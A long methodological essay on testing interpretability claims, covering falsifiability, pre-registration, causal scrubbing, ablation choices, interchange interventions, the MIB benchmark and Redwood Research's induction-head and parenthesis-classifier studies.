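### Leavitt and Morcos on intuition

Complaints about loose claims in interpretability are older than most work on language models. Leavitt and Morcos argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) that the field relied too heavily on intuition, and they examined two popular kinds of work.

Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision, such as a cat's ears. Leavitt and Morcos cited experiments in which many of these methods produced almost the same map after researchers reset all the network's weights. The maps often resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network. People also notice edges, so the maps looked right whether or not they reflected the network. In one study, people who saw the maps got no better at predicting the network's answers, and a later study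 found only a weak improvement.

The other case was the habit of explaining a network through single neurons that respond to one kind of thing. Experiments that disabled neurons one at a time suggested that these selective neurons were no more important than the confusing ones. Disabling a well-known "sentiment neuron" barely affected how well its network detected sentiment. Leavitt and Morcos had also trained networks with a penalty on selectivity, and found that the networks mostly did fine without selectivity and sometimes did better. Another study, however, found that neurons selective for linguistic features mattered more than others.

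They then took one idea through four versions:

1. Very weak: feature-selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function. Nobody can tell what "foundation" rules out.
2. Weak: if selectivity matters, networks should contain selective neurons. This could fail, but some such neurons might turn up by chance, or exist without mattering.
3. Average: if selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, ablating selective neurons should lower accuracy. This names a causal role and an experiment.
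4. Strong: ablating neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. If networks rely more on combinations of neurons, then removing a combination that represents curves should do more damage than removing single neurons.

The last version is better mainly because it includes a rival and a result that would favour the rival. It still doesn't cover all eight items, because it doesn't name a network or a measure of selectivity, or specify how closely the damage must follow selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos also thought it separated what is necessary from what is sufficient, but both experiments remove something, so they test only what is necessary.

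### What critics asked for in 2026

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue for using interpretability to evaluate models, but only once its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A falsifiable claim about the cause of a fault needs a stable causal unit, predictable effects of intervening on it, and clear criteria for success or failure. A reproducible method finds the same mechanism across runs and small changes to the input. A predictive claim implies what will happen on untested inputs.

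Lee and colleagues imagine a model that translates English into Spanish, trained on texts where every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. One neuron controls whether the model writes the masculine "el". "This neuron detects doctors" and "this neuron detects men" fit the training texts equally well, but only the first implies that the model is biased. Sentences about women doctors, or about men with other jobs, would distinguish the two explanations. They also cite a real case, in which a feature for refusing requests, found on chat-formatted text, failed to carry over to ordinary web text in the same model.

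They grade four families of methods, and none meets all three standards. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility. Concept bottleneck models, which make a network base its decisions on concepts that experts have labelled, fail on prediction. Attention maps fail on all three. These one-word grades cover whole families, and a particular claim can do better than its family. For instance, the claim about where head 1.6 attends is easy to falsify.

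Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, ask authors to disclose the assumptions under which a causal claim follows from the data (economists call such a claim "identified"). They list three for activation patching, in which researchers replace activations in a run on one input with activations from a run on another. The circuit has to include every pathway that matters, the patch must not activate a pathway that is normally idle, and the metric has to capture the behaviour in question. A high score doesn't establish that these assumptions hold, because a patch can change the output through a normally idle pathway.

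Under their proposal, the abstract would make clear whether the claim is causal and what identifies it. The main text would number the assumptions and give evidence for each, along with a test, an analysis of what happens if the assumption is false, or a finding that would count against it. The authors would also explain how their conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed.

Lin and Liu checked ten prominent papers and found that none had a section on identification assumptions. Four stated no assumptions explicitly: Conmy and colleagues' paper on finding circuits automatically, Huang and colleagues' paper on descriptions of neurons, and two Anthropic papers on sparse autoencoders, by Bricken and colleagues and Templeton and colleagues. The other six, whose first authors were Wang, Wu, Geiger, Makelov, Dunefsky and Canby, discussed some assumptions.

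The audit is weaker than it sounds, because one person coded the ten papers and Lin and Liu had picked them deliberately. A larger audit also found no such section in any of 30 papers, but its coders read only abstracts and basic details, so they could hardly have found one in the main text. Lin and Liu also fault Wang's 2023 paper for ignoring a concern that Makelov's paper didn't raise until 2024. Still, the case for stating assumptions doesn't depend on how many papers omit them. The more serious worry, which Lin and Liu acknowledge, is that authors will paste in a standard paragraph. A reviewer can guard against that by asking what finding would count against each assumption.

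### Four bars set in advance

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) set four numerical pass marks before analysing a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 weights. The network takes strings of three kinds of brackets and predicts, among other things, how many brackets are open at each position and whether the string is still valid. McCann's explanation assigns a role to each part of the network, such as counting open brackets for one head. McCann then trained four more networks from different random starts, with the same input and output weights, and checked whether the explanation also held for them.

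| Bar | What it measures | Required | Original network | Four other networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Distance between the predicted and actual output probabilities (KL divergence, 0 if identical) | below 0.0001 | 0.000174 | three passed, one at 0.00019 |
| Parametric | Largest mean squared difference in weights, after alignment | below 0.001 | 0 | 0.26 to 0.30 |
| Causal | Correlation of predicted and measured effects of patching one part | above 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.52 to 0.69 |
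| Predictive | Correlation of predicted and measured losses from ablating one part | above 0.99 | 0.9997 | 0.52 to 0.69 |

The original network missed the behavioural pass mark by a factor of 1.74. McCann reported the miss without changing the pass mark, and traced it mostly to the network's tendency to spread its probability between neighbouring depths.

The three passes on the original network are worthless as evidence, as McCann acknowledges. The plan had called for a hand-written program as the explanation, but McCann used the trained network itself, with roles attached to its parts, so the weights were bound to match. The plan had also called for a quick approximation to predict the effects of patching, but its correlation with the measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59 across five networks. McCann replaced it with a formula that equals the measured effect by mathematical necessity,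 apart from small numerical errors. This turned a clear failure into a guaranteed pass, which doesn't meet Mayo's standard however early the pass mark was set. The behavioural test was the only one the original network could have failed, but it compares the network's outputs with the correct answers, which a network could produce by some other mechanism.

McCann calls a change to the training penalty the project's one deviation from the plan, but the paper also discloses a new predictor, a new form of explanation, and a test on a tenth of the planned samples. Because the paper reports all these changes, a reviewer can discount the results they affected.

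The failures on the other networks were more useful. A standard comparison had matched 98% of the features that sparse autoencoders found in the different networks, which made the networks look nearly identical inside. But when McCann applied an autoencoder trained on one network to another's activations, it reconstructed them worse than guessing their average would. A single rotation of the activations restored almost all of the lost accuracy. The networks seemed to hold similar information in differently rotated coordinates.

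McCann also tried this idea on nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, a language model with about 70 million weights. After rotation, the autoencoder explained 85% to 99% of the variation in the other copies' activations. But rotation doesn't account for everything. In the bracket networks, the best alignment McCann found missed the parametric bar by a factor of about 280. In Pythia, individual features' activations matched only loosely after rotation, with average correlations of 0.25 to 0.44.

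### Exploring before testing

Olah and Jermyn, in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, think interpretability is too young for researchers to know which hypotheses to test. A physicist in the 1800s who listed possible sources of the Sun's energy would have missed nuclear physics. Robert Hooke needed no statistics to discover cells, because what he saw under the microscope was too intricate to be noise or a fault in the lens. They also warn that a metric may not track the property the researcher cares about. In their own group's work, one method for training sparse autoencoders looked promising on summary numbers until someone inspected the features.

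Nobody can pre-register a discovery, but researchers can explore freely on one set of data, write down the resulting claim, and test it on data they haven't looked at. Vaccaro's answer to this objection is that exploration is welcome as long as researchers label it. McCann's rotation idea came from failures on the small networks and then mostly held up on Pythia.

The test data have to be free of the quirks of the data used to form the claim. The sentences in the study of "John" and "Mary" came from 15 templates. If researchers explore on half of those sentences and test on the other half, a claim that merely fits quirks of the templates will pass. It is better to hold back whole templates and, for a claim about language models in general, whole models.

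Another objection is that pre-registration achieves nothing when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments need it most. In a simulation, Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of one experiment on whether language models' estimates drift towards a number they have just read, as people's do. Depending on the version, the effect was strongly positive, absent or strongly negative. A dishonest researcher can still run the test first and register it afterwards. Vaccaro's template asks for a history of pilot runs and a statement that data collection hasn't begun, which makes such deception riskier but doesn't prevent it.

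Some interpretability researchers already work this way. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, drafted abstracts for both possible outcomes before running 15,840 analyses. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) labels each analysis by whether its rules came before the results, and reports a gain of 6.4 points as "UNCLEAR" because the plan had required 8.25. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a study of geometry inside Google's Gemma model, reports the reverse of what it predicted. The decision rule was already in writing, so readers have little reason to suspect that anyone adjusted the analysis to get that result.

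### Rewriting a vague sentence

"The middle layers encode whether a request is harmful, and a safety circuit processes this into a refusal" left almost everything open. For an imaginary chat model with 32 layers, and with illustrative numbers, a researcher could write this instead:

> When this model receives a single English request in its chat format, it refuses harmful requests because of one direction in the residual stream after layer 14, at the last token of the request. This direction, saved in the attached file, represents whether the user intends harm. We will test this claim on 500 new pairs of requests that share alarming words but differ in purpose, using only pairs where the model refuses the harmful request and answers the other. In each pair, we will swap the two requests' values along the direction. The claim passes if and only if the swap reverses both responses in at least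 80% of pairs, by the attached rule for what counts as a refusal, and moving the activations equally far in a random direction reverses both in at most 5%.

One pair might be "How do I stop someone stealing my car?" and "How do I steal someone's car?" If the direction only tracked alarming words, its value would be about the same for both questions, so swapping the values would change little and the claim would fail.

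However, a direction that only triggers refusal would also pass. The researcher should follow the advice of Hu and colleagues and add a prediction that distinguishes harmful intent from refusal. To test it, the researcher repeats the swap with a different prompt, which instructs the model to judge whether a request is harmful. If the direction represents harmful intent, the model's output should now label the car owner's question harmful. If it only triggers refusal, the model might decline to answer, but its verdict shouldn't change. This test needs its own pass mark, and the researcher should also state the assumption that the swap doesn't activate a normally inactive pathway.

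The new claim covers much less than the old sentence. It no longer mentions a "safety circuit", because the test doesn't show how later layers produce the refusal. It also leaves out long conversations, other languages and text outside the chat format. The refusal feature that didn't carry over to web text is a good reason not to assume that the model behaves the same way in those cases. If the swap reverses only 60% of the pairs, the researcher may suspect, perhaps correctly, that layer 18 matters too, but testing that will take another 500 pairs.

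## Testing a claim about components with causal scrubbing

The rewritten claim about refusals mainly predicts the result of one kind of swap. An explanation with several parts makes many predictions, and a researcher who designs the experiments by hand can easily miss some or favour the ones likely to hold. Causal scrubbing derives the experiments mechanically from the claim. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues call a hypothesis an "intervention blacklist" in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. The hypothesis rules out certain swaps of activations, and the test simultaneously makes as many of the other swaps as possible.

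### The three parts of a hypothesis

A researcher has to write the hypothesis down as three things:

1. **G**, a graph of the model's own calculation. Each node is a step, and each arrow carries a result to a later step. The graph ends in the quantity to explain, usually the loss, so it includes the correct answers as well as the model. Researchers can divide the calculation up however they like, as long as G gives the same result as the model on every input in the dataset.
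2. **I**, the interpretation, a smaller graph whose nodes compute things that people can understand.
3. **c**, a map that pairs each node of I with its own node of G. Wherever I has an arrow between two nodes, G must have one between their partners.

The map doesn't specify how an activation encodes information. If it pairs node A with the question "is the first number above 3?", the test checks only whether inputs with the same answer are interchangeable at A. Under the hypothesis, nodes of G with no counterpart in I are unimportant.

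In Chan and colleagues' example, a model reads three numbers. Nodes A, B and C each receive all three numbers, D receives their results, and the loss compares D's result with the correct answer. The hypothesis is that A checks whether the first number exceeds 3, B does the same for the second number, D computes whether at least one check succeeded, and C and the third number don't matter. Let's also suppose that the correct answer is "yes" whenever either of the first two numbers exceeds 3, and that the model always gets it right.

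### Which swaps the hypothesis permits

Under the hypothesis, a researcher can replace a node's activation with its activation on any input that gives the partner node in I the same value. The researcher can also replace the value of anything the hypothesis treats as unimportant with its value on any input.

Suppose the model is reading (5, 6, 7), and we want to bring in activations from (8, 0, 4):

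| Node | Claimed role | On (5, 6, 7) | On (8, 0, 4) | Swap permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Is the first number above 3? | yes | yes | yes |
| B | Is the second number above 3? | yes | no | no |
| C | none | – | – | yes |
| D | Is either above 3? | yes | yes | yes |

We can also make the second kind of replacement in a node's inputs. Only the first number should matter to A, so we can run A on (5, 0, 4), taking the last two numbers from the other input.

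### Working back from the output

The full test combines these swaps, starting at the output:

1. Pick a reference input at random and keep its correct answer.
2. Look at the nodes that feed the current node. For each one that has a partner in I, pick a random input that agrees with the reference at that partner. This input becomes the reference for everything further upstream of that node.
3. For all the unimportant nodes that feed the current node, pick one random input and use their activations on it.
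4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every path has reached the input, then calculate forwards and record the loss.
5. Do this many times and compare the average loss with the intact model's.

In one run worked by hand, the reference is (5, 6, 7), with the correct answer "yes". For D, we draw an input whose first or second number exceeds 3, here (8, 0, 4), which becomes the reference for everything that feeds D. For A, we draw an input whose first number is above 3, here (4, 9, 2). For B, we draw one whose second number is not above 3, because the second number of (8, 0, 4) is 0, and get (1, 2, 8). For C, we can draw any input, say (0, 7, 5).

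A then keeps its 4 and takes its other two numbers from a random input, (6, 1, 3), so it runs on (4, 1, 3). B keeps its 2 and takes the rest from (0, 5, 9), so it runs on (0, 2, 9). The test now uses only the correct answer from (5, 6, 7). If the hypothesis is right, A still outputs "yes", B outputs "no", and D outputs "yes", which matches that answer.

The order matters because replacing D's input first gave D a yes and a no, where (5, 6, 7) would have given it two yeses. The hypothesis implies that this makes no difference. Drawing A and B to agree with one shared reference also makes each pair of answers appear as often as it does in the data.

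Now suppose the hypothesis is backwards, and A actually checks the second number and B the first. The intact model still makes no mistakes, and ablating either node still harms performance, so an ordinary ablation could easily miss the error. In the run above, however, A reads a 1 and outputs "no", B reads a 0 and outputs "no", and D wrongly outputs "no".

One wrong answer proves little if the model is imperfect, so the test uses average accuracy. If each number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, the scrubbed model is right in about 73% of runs. Shuffling the model's answers among the inputs would also give 73%, because 84% of the correct answers are "yes". On a scale where shuffled answers score 0% and the intact model scores 100%, the hypothesis therefore scores 0%.

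### Why a more specific claim can fail in more ways

A cautious researcher could claim only that D computes whether either number exceeds 3, dropping the claims about A, B and C. There are 1,000 possible inputs, and for a reference with the answer "yes" this claim permits 840 replacements for D. The full hypothesis permits separate choices for A, B and C, which makes 840 million combinations. The model with the roles reversed fails the test of the full hypothesis but passes the test of the cautious claim, as it should, because that claim doesn't specify the roles.

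At the other extreme, a researcher could claim that every node matters and that each passes on everything it receives. This claim permits no swaps that could change anything, so it scores 100% on any model. Readers therefore can't interpret a score without knowing which swaps the claim permitted. One useful measure is how many different inputs went into a single run. *Causal scrubbing* reports up to 51 for Redwood's most detailed hypothesis about a small model that checks parentheses.

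Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, later regretted presenting it as a test of hypotheses. He now prefers to say that it works out one especially aggressive prediction of a hypothesis, which researchers can then compare with what the model does.

### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

The value a researcher substitutes for an activation determines which claim the experiment tests. Besides zero and resampling ablation, researchers often use mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average activation over the dataset. Researchers usually mean that the activation carries no information that matters for the task, not that the model never uses it. If the model never used it, even an enormous replacement value would do no harm, but such a value would wreck almost any model. *Causal scrubbing* recommends resampling to test the claim about information, because the replacement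 has all the usual properties of the activation except its connection to the current input.

Suppose a component outputs +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half, for reasons unrelated to the task. Replacing its output with either zero or its mean gives the rest of the network a 0, a value it has never received. If the model then breaks down, a researcher may conclude that the component carried important information, even though the model would have worked with either +1 or −1.

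Zero ablation can also make an important part look useless. Some networks are trained with random parts switched off, and they can learn a backup that takes over when a part outputs zero. Resampling doesn't trigger the backup, so the damage is visible.

Resampling can still produce combinations of activations that never occur together in normal use, and this is a real worry with 51 inputs in one run. A low score might then reflect the odd combination rather than an error in the claim. The earlier test with gentler replacements was meant to check this possibility.

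Comparisons between types of ablation need care as well. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found better circuits when they replaced activations with ones from chosen alternative inputs than when they used averages or constants optimised to do little harm. They expected this result because they also scored the circuits using replacements from alternative inputs.

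Even zeroing a single attention head can go wrong. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), a study of GPT-2 small, first required a fix to its own ablation code. The paper recommends checking what the code actually sets to zero, using a metric that still has room to fall, and comparing the head with matched heads on data not used to choose it.

### Interchange interventions

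Every swap in causal scrubbing should change nothing, whereas an interchange intervention can also test a swap that should change the output in a specific way. The researcher runs the model on a base input, replaces one part's activation with the one it has on a second input (the source), makes the same change in the algorithm that supposedly explains the model, and checks whether the two outputs match.

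In the example with three numbers, suppose the base input is (5, 0, 7) and we give A its activation on (1, 2, 8). In the algorithm, the first check now fails and the second had already failed, so the model's answer should change from "yes" to "no". Causal scrubbing would never make this swap, because the first number passes its check in one input and fails it in the other.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) provides the theory behind this kind of test. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if intervening on the network and translating the result into the algorithm's terms always gives the same result as translating the intervention first and carrying it out on the algorithm. In practice, researchers usually compare only the outputs of the two and report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions on which the outputs agree.

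Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that takes two pairs of shapes and answers "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. Suppose the base input has a matching first pair and a mismatched second pair, so the answer is "false". If we replace the activation of the part for the second pair with its activation on a source input where that pair matches, the answer should become "true". With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs, which give 6,561 combinations of a base and one source and 531,441 of a base and two sources. Geiger and colleagues had set the network's weights by hand to follow the algorithm, and they used code to confirm that the two agreed on every intervention, whereas researchers can only test a sample of interventions on a language model.

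Geiger and colleagues point out that causal scrubbing uses the algorithm only to choose inputs and never intervenes on it. The empty claim that every node passes on everything can therefore score 100%. An interchange test would reject that claim because its algorithm doesn't produce the model's answers. But scrubbing is stricter when one part feeds several later ones, because it can give each a different replacement, while a simple interchange intervention sets a single value for all of them. This matters for claims about attention heads, whose queries and keys may draw on the same earlier layer.

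Neither test makes the other redundant, and a researcher who has written down G, I and c has most of what they need to run both. I expect a sceptical reviewer to find the interchange test more convincing, because it's harder to predict a particular change by luck than to predict no change.

### False explanations that pass

The 2023 follow-up *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* tested the method on small artificial calculations for which the correct explanation was known. One calculation added four digits from left to right, and the hypotheses covered all 24 orders in which it could have added them. The correct order had an error of 0, while shuffled answers gave 68.2. Swapping the first two digits made no difference, because their sum is the same in either order. The error grew as the hypothesis got more of the additions wrong, so the method can rank false explanations as well as reject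 them.

Causal scrubbing can also give a false explanation a perfect score. Another calculation added up several digits and a final number that was either +1 or −1, but its total was always 2 too high. The false hypothesis was that the final number didn't matter. Scrubbing replaced that number at random, which left the error at 2 in half the cases, cut it to 0 in a quarter and raised it to 4 in a quarter. The average error was still 2, so the hypothesis recovered 100% of the performance. *Practical pitfalls* therefore recommends reporting results for individual inputs, which would have shown the changes, and warns that such cancellation is more likely when the model is bad at the task.

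Several commenters suggested comparing the scrubbed model's output with the intact model's on each input. Shlegeris objected that an explanation would then have to account for all the random interference inside the model, even interference that doesn't affect whether the mechanism will work elsewhere. That's a fair objection to using this comparison as the only score, but I don't think it's a reason to leave it out.

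Mechanisms can also cancel each other out. In the "John and Mary" task, some heads in GPT-2 lower the score for the right name. For illustration, suppose one mechanism adds 8 points to that score, a second adds 4, and an opposing one subtracts 4. The intact model scores 8. If a hypothesis includes only the first mechanism, scrubbing removes the effects of the other two and the model still scores 8, so the hypothesis looks complete even though it omits two mechanisms. Noise causes a subtler version of the same problem. If a hypothesis splits one noisy term into two halves that are resampled separately, the noise partly averages out, and the scrubbed model can do better than it should.

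*Causal scrubbing* acknowledges several other limits:

- **Correlated features.** For the imaginary translator, "detects doctors" and "detects men" permit exactly the same swaps on the training texts, so they get the same score. The authors' reply is that this is a common way for an explanation to be partly correct, and that how much it matters depends on the kind of reliability someone needs.
- **No matching data.** A claim may permit swaps only between texts with a certain first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a certain surname at three others. Probably only one text on the web fits. The algorithm can then only swap that text with itself, so the claim passes without any test. Claims about continuous quantities have a similar problem, because two inputs rarely have exactly the same value. The authors suggest generating matching inputs for the first case and allowing near matches for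 the second, though they had not settled how near matches should work.
- **Cost.** Each path through the interpretation gets its own inputs. With two nodes in each of 20 layers, all connected to the next layer, there are about a million paths. Redwood's researchers confirmed that the cost can grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation, and said they had made several attempts to fix it.

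A true claim can also mislead readers about how much it covers. *Practical pitfalls* describes a calculation that compares 1/x with 1/y for positive numbers. The hypothesis "it checks whether x is greater than y" scores perfectly because the two comparisons always agree, but a reader might wrongly conclude that the model compares x and y directly. Shlegeris replied that the method can tell algorithms apart if the hypothesis spells out their steps. The hypothesis "this part sorts the list" would pass on a model that uses either quicksort or mergesort, but a hypothesis that breaks quicksort into several nodes would fail on the mergesort model.

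### An adversary who adds what the hypothesis left out

To remedy this, *causal scrubbing* proposes letting an adversary make the hypothesis more specific in whatever way changes the score the most. In the example with three mechanisms, the adversary would add the opposing one, which lowers the scrubbed score from 8 to 4. The hypothesis's author then has to find the mechanism that supplies the missing 4 points. In principle, the exchange continues until no addition changes the score much.

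"More specific" has a slightly different meaning here. The adversary names something the hypothesis had treated as unimportant, which forbids some swaps that were permitted before. A claim can therefore be too loose because it exempts so much of the model from swaps that nothing gets tested, or because it leaves out parts whose effects happen to cancel.

Adding detail doesn't expose every false claim. In the sum that comes out 2 too high, the average error stays at 2 whatever the adversary adds about the final number, because random swaps raise that number as often as they lower it. A commenter on *Practical pitfalls* suggested letting the adversary pick the single worst swap that the hypothesis permits. The adversary would then always put in +1, which would raise the average error from 2 to 3 and expose the false claim. But a worst case gives less information about how wrong a hypothesis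 is.

The adversary was still a proposal in 2022. It requires a way to merge two hypotheses into one, and Redwood had no general method for cases where they divide the network in incompatible ways. A reviewer can still run an informal version by choosing a few components that the hypothesis ignores, protecting them from scrubbing, and checking whether the score changes. A large change in either direction means the explanation is incomplete.

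### Tests and benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Few researchers have used the full algorithm. Shlegeris says this is because it is moderately annoying to implement and makes people's explanations look bad, "IMO because they actually are unimpressive". Another commenter replied that researchers had used it with some success on very small models. Resampling has been adopted more widely than the full algorithm, and *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) credits causal scrubbing with making resampling a common alternative to mean ablation.

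*MIB* has become a shared yardstick. Its first track tests whether a method can find the right circuit, by replacing everything outside the circuit with activations from a fixed alternative input. For a circuit $C$ in a network $N$,

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the gap between the model's scores for two competing answers and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated. Mueller and colleagues calculate this at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, so that nobody can pick a flattering size. They then measure how far the results lie from 1 on average. Random circuits score about 0.7 on the "John and Mary" task, while the best methods get to between 0.01 and 0.03. On a harder set of science questions the best score was 0.18. These numbers concern where the circuit is, and a circuit can do very well without anyone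 knowing what its parts compute.

The second track uses interchange interventions to test what the parts compute. One hypothesis is that models add two-digit numbers by carrying the one. Researchers give the model 17 + 25 and replace the features that supposedly hold the carry with their values from 30 + 47, where the units don't carry. If the hypothesis is right, the answer changes from 42 to 32. The best alignment that Mueller and colleagues found predicted the output in 65% of cases for Llama-3.1 8B and 44% for Gemma-2 2B. For the final answer to multiple-choice science questions, the best alignments reached 99% or more. The lower scores for addition could mean either that these models don't simply carry the one or that the researchers looked for the carry in the wrong place.

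A 2025 competition used the same benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining methods helped find circuits, and that non-linear maps between activations and concepts substantially improved scores in the second track. The higher scores call for caution, because a flexible enough map can make a false algorithm fit.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turns the usual claims about circuits into formal statistical tests. Removing 20% of the connections from two published circuits had little effect on how well the circuits matched the model, so they contained unnecessary connections. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still see a need for standardised evaluation and propose a framework with five dimensions.

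Sampling error is easier to fix. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, complains that researchers typically run a few thousand interventions and report a single number without any margin of error. For a score between 0 and 1, a standard bound gives the number of runs needed to be within $\varepsilon$ of the true average with probability $1-\delta$:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

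An estimate within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence requires 738 runs, and one within 2 points requires about 4,600. These figures hold only if the researcher fixes the number of runs in advance. A researcher who checks the results along the way and stops when they look good needs a different kind of interval, which Asiaee also provides.

The true average depends on which interventions the researcher samples. If a test swaps each variable in the algorithm with 10% probability, most of the model stays intact and a mediocre explanation may do well. At 50%, the test is much more severe. The researcher should therefore fix both the pass mark and the rule for choosing swaps before the first run.

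## Interpreting a partial pass

Researchers can use a pass mark to decide whether a claim failed, but not to interpret a score of 60%. The claim might be false, or true of only one mechanism among several, or the swaps might have disrupted the model. Redwood Research ran into this problem in studies of induction heads and of a small model that checks parentheses. In both, the researchers revised their explanation several times and never reached a full pass.

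### The loss-recovered formula

Redwood's researchers report loss recovered, which places the model's performance during the test on a scale from 0% for a chosen baseline to 100% for the intact model:

$$R = \frac{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{intact}}} \times 100\%$$

Here $L_{\text{intact}}$ is the loss of the untouched model, $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is its loss after the swaps that the hypothesis permits, and $L_{\text{baseline}}$ is its loss after the researchers destroy what they want to explain. The figure can be negative, and it can exceed 100% if the swaps happen to lower the loss. The researchers cautioned that it isn't really a fraction of anything and only makes losses easier to compare.

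The score for a partial pass depends heavily on the baseline. In the induction study, the baseline is the loss without the contribution of heads 1.5 and 1.6, which is 0.213. The intact model's loss is 0.160, so every score is a percentage of the 0.053 that these two heads contribute. A scrubbed loss of 0.1945 scores 35%. If the baseline had been a badly damaged model with a loss of 1.0, the same result would have scored 96%.

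### The textbook account of induction

According to the textbook account, an induction head's queries and values depend only on the token embeddings, and its keys depend only on the previous-token head. Redwood's researchers first tested these claims one at a time. They recovered 90% for values, 79% for keys and 51% for queries. The test of the keys was fairly strict because it also assumed that the previous-token head always attends to the position just before.

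Testing all three claims at once recovered 35%. With an illustrative pass mark of 80%, the claim about values passes, the claim about keys just misses, and the account as a whole clearly fails.

The product of the three separate scores is 36%, which is within two points of the joint score, and the same is true for each of the later versions below. This pattern may be peculiar to this model, but if it holds for larger explanations, ten claims that each recover 90% on their own would recover about 35% together. A reviewer who sees only separate tests of the parts should expect the whole explanation to score lower.

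When Redwood's researchers described the experiment to some of the people who wrote the induction heads paper, they predicted the low score roughly correctly. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a published dialogue, Ryan Greenblatt, Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) disagree about what the original work had claimed. Nanda, who co-wrote the first account of these heads, says it showed that one term in a head's calculation performs induction, not that the head does nothing else. The participants' guesses at how much "they do induction" explains ranged from under 1% on one measure to 10–20% on another. The 35% score therefore refutes the claim that the textbook account is the whole mechanism, but not the claim that it is part of the mechanism.

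### Four refinements

Redwood's researchers then asked what useful information their swaps had destroyed, and changed the hypothesis to protect it.

| Version | What changed | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | – | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1 | All first-layer heads can contribute, but with attention patterns from another text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
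| 2 | Queries and keys can draw on the current token and the two before it | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3 | Four first-layer heads feed the queries and keys without any restriction | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4 | As version 2, but for queries, three of those heads count as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

Version 1 is based on the observation that many first-layer heads attend partly to the current token. These heads change the token's representation in a predictable way, and the induction heads have probably adapted to this change during training. Version 2 allows for matches on more than one token. In the Dursley text, both "D" and "urs" match the earlier occurrence, and together they are stronger evidence than "urs" alone that "ley" comes next.

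Version 3 deals with three heads that attend to every earlier copy of the current token. When the current token is "Democratic", for example, head 0.2 attends to every earlier "Democratic". An attention pattern from another text points to the wrong positions, so the swaps in version 2 did a lot of damage. Version 3 runs these three heads and the previous-token head normally, and recovers 91%. But it makes almost no claim about what the four heads do, so it could hardly be wrong about them.

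Version 4 does make such a claim. The first layer reads only token embeddings, and every copy of a token has the same embedding, so attending to an earlier copy should give the same output as attending to the current token. The researchers split the output of each of the three heads into what it would be if the head attended only to the current token, plus an error term, and replaced the error term with the one from another text. If the claim had been badly wrong, the score for queries would have dropped sharply, but it fell only from 98% to 97%.

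The researchers preferred version 4, at 86%, to version 3, at 91%, because version 4 permits more swaps and still keeps most of the performance. The five-point loss comes mainly from the keys, where version 4 restores the restrictions on the previous-token head that version 3 had dropped, and not from the new claim.

In an appendix to the study, the researchers try to recover some of the missing points. The previous-token head behaves unusually after certain quotation marks, after "a" and "an", and at full stops and the word "to". Treating all these positions as one "atypical" class raises the total by three points, to 89%. The researchers call this version clearly somewhat wrong, since the head does different things in different atypical cases. Someone who values simplicity may also not think the gain justifies adding a list of exceptions.

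Even version 4 is mostly a claim about where the induction heads get their information. In the formal hypothesis, each node passes on what it receives, so the 86% isn't direct evidence that the heads compare tokens and copy the match. The researchers also used each score to decide on the next version, so confirming version 4 would require setting a pass mark and testing that version on new texts.

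### The parenthesis classifier

The second model is a transformer with three layers and two heads per layer. It classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced, such as "(())", or unbalanced, such as "())(". It is right 99.99% of the time on random strings.

Redwood's researchers thought that the model runs two tests. The count test checks whether the string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and the horizon test checks whether, reading from right to left, the opening ones outnumber the closing ones at any point. Their first hypothesis was that heads 1.0 and 2.0 carry the result of the count test and head 2.1 carries the result of the horizon test. This hypothesis recovered 88% of the loss, relative to a baseline with shuffled answers.

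Other evidence suggested that heads 1.0 and 2.0 also check whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis. Adding this check to their role raised the score to 93% and halved the loss on balanced strings, from 1.31 to 0.65. The researchers admit that nobody could have guessed from the 88% score alone that the role was slightly wrong. The two versions agree on most strings, so a test based on average loss barely distinguishes them.

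They then made the claim more specific in two places:

- **The count test.** Heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information from head 0.0, which computes the proportion of opening parentheses. This recovered 88%. Giving those paths head 0.0's output on a random string still recovered 84%, so the claim that this output matters there was worth only about four points.
- **The horizon test.** Head 2.1 receives a separate result from every position in the string. This recovered 77% at first, and 84% once the researchers allowed for head 0.0 paying some attention to earlier positions as well as later ones.

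With both additions, the hypothesis recovered 72%. The extra losses roughly added up, as one would expect if the two parts had separate flaws.

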